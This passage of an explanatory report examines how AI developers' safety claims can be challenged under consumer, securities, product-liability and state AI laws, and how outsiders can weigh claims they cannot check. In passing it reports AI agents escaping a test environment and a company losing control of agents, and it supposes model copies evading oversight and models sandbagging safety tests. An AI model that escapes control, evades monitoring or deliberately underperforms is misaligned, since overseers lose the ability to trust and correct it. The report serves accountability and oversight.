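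To win on deception, the states must identify specific statements and show that they were likely to mislead. Harmful conversations are strong evidence against a promise that ChatGPT never gives dangerous advice, but much weaker evidence against a promise to work on reducing it. The states' strongest evidence would be internal records showing that OpenAI knew how often a harm occurred while telling parents something different. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven private lawsuits made a similar allegation in November 2025, claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

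Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants, and its opening paragraph consists of the words "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The total could be very large if a court counted each affected user as a separate violation.

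Meta's experience suggests that companies can find such cases worth settling. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, while only eight states, most of them small, are suing OpenAI.

California's November suit concerns different claims, about how OpenAI tests its models. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure testing environments and constant oversight while knowing that its models could be deceptive and destructive. Several states had already noted in an August letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that the supposedly "secure and isolated" environment was neither. The agents' escape shows that a statement describing the environment as secure was false at that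 time. Whether the statement was misleading when OpenAI made it depends partly on what staff had found before then.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. A company spokesperson replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company", so the state is likely to ask first for records of those incidents if the case reaches the stage where both sides exchange documents.

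### Investors

Securities law applies when a developer, public or private, misleads people who buy its shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases over "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. These cases were about whether the companies used AI as they said, which is easier to check than whether a model is safe.

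The SEC's 2022 case against Boeing is a better precedent. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The SEC alleged that Boeing and its chief executive knew by then that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million and the executive paid $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could compare the public statement with internal records that ordinary shareholders did not have.

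AI developers often phrase safety claims as opinions, such as "we believe the risk is very low". Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, an opinion in a share offering can be misleading if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Suppose a developer wrote that its staff considered the risk low, but had surveyed only 16 of them with leading questions. The opinion could be sincere and still mislead investors about how much work supported it.

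Investors must also show that the falsehood caused their loss. If shares fall from $50 to $42 on the day a hidden test result comes out, some or all of the $8 may be recoverable. If the whole market fell 10% that day, investors would recover much less. A company faces more legal risk from an offering document for newly registered shares, because buyers can generally sue over a material misstatement in it without proving intent.

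### People who are injured

In a product liability case, an injured person usually has to prove that the product had a defect, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and that the defect caused the injury. They may not need to prove that the developer lied. A false safety claim still matters as evidence because it may explain why the person trusted the product. An internal test that contradicts the claim can also show that the developer knew of the danger.

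American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product or a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case against Character.AI proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Causation is often harder to prove, especially when a third party used the model to commit a crime.

A new EU directive on product liability will make these cases easier. It counts software and AI systems as products if they go on sale after December 9, 2026. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Few other rules put a developer at a disadvantage for keeping evidence secret. The company can still try to rebut the presumption, and the claimant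 still has to prove the damage.

### One false claim under each law

Suppose the developer of M-7 has $2 billion in annual revenue and writes in the model's system card: "In final testing, our safeguards blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons." The 99% figure came from an earlier version. In the final test, the released version's safeguards blocked only 364 of 400 requests, or 91%. The head of safety emailed the 91% figure to the executive who approved the card.

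| Law | Would the developer be liable? | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably. The claim is about managing a catastrophic risk, and the email makes good faith hard to argue | Up to $1 million for one violation |
| RAISE Act | Probably, if the developer makes the claim after January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer negligently or intentionally repeats the 99% figure in reply to a formal request; a public claim alone is less clear | Up to $60 million |
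| Consumer law | Possibly. The figure is false, but the developer may argue that people buying an office assistant didn't care about it | Depends on how the court counts violations |
| Securities law | Probably, if investors relied on the claim and lost money when the truth came out | The investors' losses, or an SEC penalty |
| Product liability | Only if someone was hurt and the weak safeguard was a cause | Compensation for the injury |

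All of these cases except product liability depend on someone finding the 91% result. An attorney general could subpoena it, or an employee could report it. An outside red team might also notice the problem if 36 of its 400 independent requests got through, which would be almost impossible at a true blocking rate of 99%.

A fraud case would be much weaker if nobody had tested the released version and the executive sincerely believed that the 99% applied to it. Liability under SB 53 would then depend on whether it was reasonable to write "in final testing" without checking that a final test had taken place. The FTC could still argue that the developer had no reasonable basis for the claim.

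The developer would be safest if the only safety claim in its system card were that M-7 has "industry-leading protections against biological misuse". A court might well treat that as puffery, even if the executive had read the email. SB 53 would still require the card to summarize the results of the developer's risk assessments, but the law sets no minimum detail for the summary. An attorney general who wanted more numbers in system cards would have to argue that omitting the 91% made the summary itself misleading.

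## Deciding what to do with a claim outsiders cannot check

A court may take years to establish whether a safety claim was true. A hospital choosing a model, or a journalist writing about one, has to decide how to treat the claim long before then.

### The argument for putting the burden on the developer

The usual argument has three premises:

1. The developer holds the evidence.
2. The developer gains if people believe the claim.
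3. Other people bear much of the risk if the claim is false.

A claim outsiders can't check should earn the developer no credit. A buyer or regulator would then decide as if the developer had not made the claim, which is different from assuming that it is false.

A developer usually has better access to evidence about its claims than outsiders do. It can look up a test result in minutes, while an outsider may have no way to find it. But even the developer can't verify some claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. A developer that discloses the tests it ran and admits their limits has met the burden of production, and nobody should accuse it of hiding evidence that doesn't exist. It still hasn't met the burden of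 persuasion, so it should replace the claim with one it can support, for example that its monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts.

Developers gain sales, investment and perhaps lighter regulation from being believed. Honest developers have this incentive too, so it isn't a sign of lying, but it does mean that a developer gives up little by making a reassuring statement. A company rarely benefits from falsely admitting a problem, however, so OpenAI's admission to California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times is somewhat credible even without supporting records. A company might still admit a small problem to draw attention away from a larger one.

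The third premise is strongest for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where the victims may never have used the product. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside the companies bear the consequences of frontier AI but have little ability to examine or contest them. The premise is weaker when the buyer bears the risk and can limit it. For example, a shop that uses M-7 to draft advertisements and checks each one can reasonably take the developer's word.

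One objection to the conclusion is that a developer may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, even if all three premises are true of it. However, companies already show confidential records to financial auditors, so legitimate secrecy justifies keeping evidence from the public, but seldom from everyone. In the rare case where no outsider may see the evidence, the claim should still get no credit, because a good reason for secrecy isn't evidence that the claim is true. This is hard on an honest developer, but under any other rule, developers could get credit for false claims by giving the same reason.

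Developers may also say less if their statements can only get them into trouble. Giving no credit to uncheckable claims avoids part of this problem, because silence earns no credit either. But it also removes a reason to make such claims, and some of them are useful. Auditors can use a specific claim to decide what to test, and employees can contradict it. Lawmakers can require developers to make certain statements, as California does, and penalize misleading omissions as well as falsehoods. Buyers can also give more weight to a precise claim that later survives a check than to a vague one that nobody could have disproved.

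### Why silence can be bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove its quality will find it hard to stay silent. They assumed that a seller could withhold information but not lie, because buyers could verify anything it disclosed.

Suppose five developers' safeguards block 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of dangerous requests. Each developer can prove its own figure at no cost. Buyers know the five figures but not which developer has which.

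- If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average, 84.8%. The developers with 99%, 95% and 90% do better by publishing.
- Buyers now know that a silent developer has either 80% or 60%, so they assume 70%. The developer with 80% publishes too.
- Only the developer with 60% is still silent, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this unraveling, and it depends on conditions that often don't hold for AI developers. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller can hide bad news if buyers aren't sure it has any information. A silent AI developer, for example, may simply not have run the test. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that sellers with fairly good news may also stay silent if disclosure would hurt their business, for instance by helping competitors. Buyers also have to be suspicious enough. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found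 that people with poor results often withheld them, and that recipients didn't lower their estimates enough in response.

Two rules would let outsiders infer more from a developer's silence about its safety results. The first would require developers to list every safety test they ran, so they couldn't pretend to have no results. The second would let them show the results to an auditor in confidence, so they would have less reason to fear that disclosure would help competitors.

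### Why unverifiable talk may say little

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied the case in which nobody can verify what the informed party says. In their best-known example, that party knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here the informed party could be an AI developer, and the number could be how safe its model is. An outsider hears the developer's message and decides how far to trust the model. The outsider wants that trust to match the true number, while the developer wants it to exceed the true number by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outsider's trust and the level that side wants.

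Suppose the developer wants its model to be trusted by b more than is warranted, and b is 0.1. Exact statements don't work, because a developer whose model is at 0.5 would say 0.6, and the audience would expect this. The developer can still credibly say whether its model is above or below 0.3. The audience responds with the midpoint of the stated range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer at exactly 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Developers below 0.3 prefer the lower response and those above it prefer the higher, so none of them gains by lying. Such rough statements work only if b is small, and once b reaches 0.25, no message carries information.

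A developer that wants as much trust as possible, however safe its AI system is, has interests even further from its audience's. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the audience would learn nothing from that developer's word alone. Real claims are somewhat more informative because a developer that lies risks lawsuits, leaks and employees who refuse to go along with it, and the model leaves out those risks.

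### How much a statement should change someone's mind

In a group of 100 safe developers and 100 unsafe ones, a developer picked at random has a 50% chance of being safe. If all the safe developers and 90 of the unsafe ones say "our model is safe", then 100 of the 190 who say it are safe, so the statement raises the chance only to about 53%.

Suppose an audit passes 95 of the safe developers and 40 of the unsafe ones. About 70% of the developers that pass (95 of 135) are safe. The audit is poor because it passes two in five unsafe developers, but it is far more informative than the statement. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of evidence. All the rates are invented.

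| What an outsider learns | Rate among safe developers | Rate among unsafe developers | Chance that the developer is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says it is safe | 100% | 90% | 53% |
| It says so, but fear of exposure keeps many unsafe developers from lying | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| It passes the audit | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| It fails the audit | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| It refuses an audit that would expose its secrets | 60% | 80% | 43% |
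| It refuses an audit that would protect its secrets | 10% | 80% | 11% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often safe developers produce it than unsafe ones do. Repeating a statement ten times adds nothing if unsafe developers would repeat it just as readily. As the last two rows show, refusing an audit is a strong warning when only a few safe developers would refuse its terms, but it means little when most of them would.

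The starting belief also matters. Someone who was already 90% confident in a developer would be 91% confident after the statement and 96% confident after the audit. "No credit" therefore slightly exaggerates how little the statement should change beliefs, but it is a sensible rule for decisions, since a shift of one to three percentage points will rarely change one.

### How accountants report missing evidence

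Auditors of company accounts often fail to get all the evidence they want, and their standards specify what to write when that happens. The main standards are ISA 705, which is international, and AS 3105, which the PCAOB applies to audits of companies listed in the United States. Auditors choose an opinion based on what went wrong and how much of the accounts it affects.

| | The problem is material but confined to one area | The problem is material and pervasive |
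|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: the accounts are right "except for" that area | Adverse opinion: the accounts as a whole are wrong |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: the accounts are right except for possible errors in that area | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

Under ISA 705, an auditor whose client withholds evidence first asks management to reconsider. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor resigns where practical and legal, or else disclaims an opinion. Under AS 3105, auditors should ordinarily disclaim when the client has significantly restricted their work, but they may not use a disclaimer to avoid reporting an error they have found.

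The Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept annual accounts if the accountant's report on them carries a disclaimer, so a listed company can't refuse to show its records without consequence. A disclaimer in an AI audit would have no such effect unless buyers or regulators decided in advance how to respond to one.

### Disclaimers and adverse inferences

In a disclaimer, the auditor states what they don't know. An auditor who draws an adverse inference goes further and takes the refusal to provide evidence as a reason to think that the evidence is unfavorable. An adverse opinion differs from both because it rests on evidence the auditor has seen.

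Courts are careful with adverse inferences. If a party to an American federal lawsuit loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them, not if it was merely careless. Under the EU's new product liability directive, disobeying a disclosure order is enough for a presumption against the company.

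Outsiders can fairly count a developer's refusal to share evidence against its AI safety claim if the evidence exists, someone asked for it specifically, the developer could have shown it in confidence without undue burden, and the developer gave no good reason for refusing. If any of these conditions is not met, an honest developer might well have refused too.

The auditor should generally leave this inference to readers and report the refusal in enough detail for them to judge it. An auditor who writes "the developer is probably hiding something" is guessing about records it hasn't seen, and gives the developer a reason to attack the whole report. The following wording adapts the accountants' opinions to M-7, the invented model from earlier sections.

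*Qualified opinion:*

> The developer claims that M-7, version 2, with filter set B, refuses at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The developer did not let us test requests in languages other than English. Except for those requests, our evidence supports the claim as of March 3, 2027.

*Adverse opinion:*

> The developer claims that no copy of M-7 tried to evade oversight during internal use between July 1 and December 31, 2026. This claim is false. The developer's own logs record three such attempts, which we describe below.

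*Disclaimer:*

> The developer claims that no copy of M-7 tried to evade oversight during internal use between July 1 and December 31, 2026. On January 11 we asked for the monitoring logs of its research cluster, which accounted for about 60% of that use. On January 18 the developer refused, citing trade secrets. It also declined our offer to read the logs on its premises without making copies. We found no other way to test the claim, so we give no opinion on whether it is true, and nobody should cite this report in support of it.

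Without the final clause, a developer could advertise that an independent auditor had "reviewed" the claim. The dates and the rejected offer let readers decide whether to treat the refusal as evidence against the claim. An auditor can publish such a paragraph only if its contract allows it to report refusals. Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI allows this for statements that OpenAI declines to confirm.

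### Employees as a check

Employees may know that a claim is false even when no auditor has seen the evidence. If they can speak safely, fewer unsafe developers will risk lying.

California's SB 53 gives employees some protection. Any employee may report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, including a misleading system card, because the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees had no legal protection for correcting such statements by their company before this law.

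Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with similar duties who has the authority to investigate. But the danger must meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, and worries that employees who can't calculate the likely harm will not report dangers.

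An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the developer's action against them. California law then requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. The reasoning is the same as for safety claims, since the developer holds the records that explain its decision. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, although the employee can also win damages and legal fees.

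SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates on what the company has done about it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The public will see little of this. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general will publish only anonymized totals and summaries, starting by January 1, 2027.

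SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to test models. New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors, including when they report dangers that break no law. The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who warn of AI risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in August 2026. The strongest is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed a version that would cover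 contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

Employers can also make compensation conditional on silence before anyone has anything to report. Sayidali and colleagues write that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

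Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three employees it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says, "We do not terminate employees for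 raising concerns".

The researchers give a different account in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still working out |
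| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents, and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired all deny leaking information to the press about how hard its newest models are to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". METR declined to comment.

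Outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation either. The company holds the investigation file and gains from being believed, but the researchers also have reputations to protect. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to publish personnel records, so OpenAI's silence about the details isn't strong evidence against its explanation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can start enforcing a rule it used to ignore. With the researchers' consent, OpenAI could let an independent investigator read the file and publish a conclusion.

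The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The effect on other employees is harder to judge. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

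The case also shows a gap in SB 53. The law protects a safety researcher who tells the attorney general that a system card is misleading, but its list of protected recipients doesn't include METR or other outside auditors. An employee could therefore be fired for telling the same thing to the auditor whose job is to check the card. Lawmakers could add recognized auditors to the list. Until they do, an audit contract should state what employees may tell the auditor and include a promise that the company won't punish them for it.

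### A decision procedure

A regulator, buyer or journalist can follow these steps in order and stop once the evidence is good enough for the decision.

1. **Ask for the evidence.** Request the specific record that would show the claim to be false, such as the number of responses the company monitored, and set a deadline. A regulator may be able to compel an answer. A buyer can make it a condition of the contract, and a journalist can publish the question.
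2. **Ask why the developer is withholding it.** The developer may say that the evidence is secret, that it doesn't exist, or that nobody knows how to test the claim. Each answer calls for a different response. If the evidence doesn't exist, the developer had no basis for the claim and should withdraw it.
3. **Seek a confidential check.** A regulator can appoint an auditor, and several buyers can share the cost of one. A journalist can ask whether any outsider has seen the evidence, and whether that person is free to say what it showed.
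4. **Discount the claim.** If nobody independent can check it, decide as if the developer had never made it. A buyer should take the precautions it would take without the claimed safeguard. A journalist should say in the same sentence as the claim that nobody outside the company has verified it. An adverse inference is justified only if the refusal meets the conditions above.
5. **Make permission to deploy depend on proof.** This is appropriate where a mistake would cause severe or irreversible harm to people who didn't choose the risk. A regulator needs legal authority to do this, but a buyer can simply refuse to switch the system on.

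How much proof to require depends on the stakes. Suppose that deploying a model brings a benefit of $1 million if it is safe and a loss of $5 million if it isn't. Deployment is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is safe exceeds five in six, or about 83%. If the odds start out even, the developer's statement raises that chance to only 53%, and one pass from the audit described above raises it to 70%, so neither is enough. Two passes would raise it to 85% if the audits' mistakes were independent, but two auditors who use the same method will probably miss the same flaws.

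Requiring proof delays useful products, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. It may also do little about models that a developer uses only internally. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. A strict proof requirement would also ban every capable model, because no developer can yet prove that its model has no hidden objective. A regulator should instead demand proof of what developers can show, such as how well their monitoring works, and restrict what the model may do to limit the risks they cannot rule out.

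Some politicians already want such a condition. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats sent Sam Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. OpenAI was free to refuse the request.

Anthropic's statement that its internal monitoring found no sandbagging shows how the steps work in practice. Outsiders should ask how many responses Anthropic monitored and how often the monitor catches sandbagging that testers have planted. Anthropic might have good reasons to keep transcripts private, but withholding a detection rate would be harder to justify. METR already works inside the company and could measure that rate in confidence. Until someone does, outsiders can't tell whether there was no sandbagging or the monitor missed it. A business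 that uses Claude to summarize meetings can accept that uncertainty, but a government that wanted Claude to test the safety of other AI systems should insist on the detection rate first, because a model that deliberately underperformed at that job could let a dangerous system pass.
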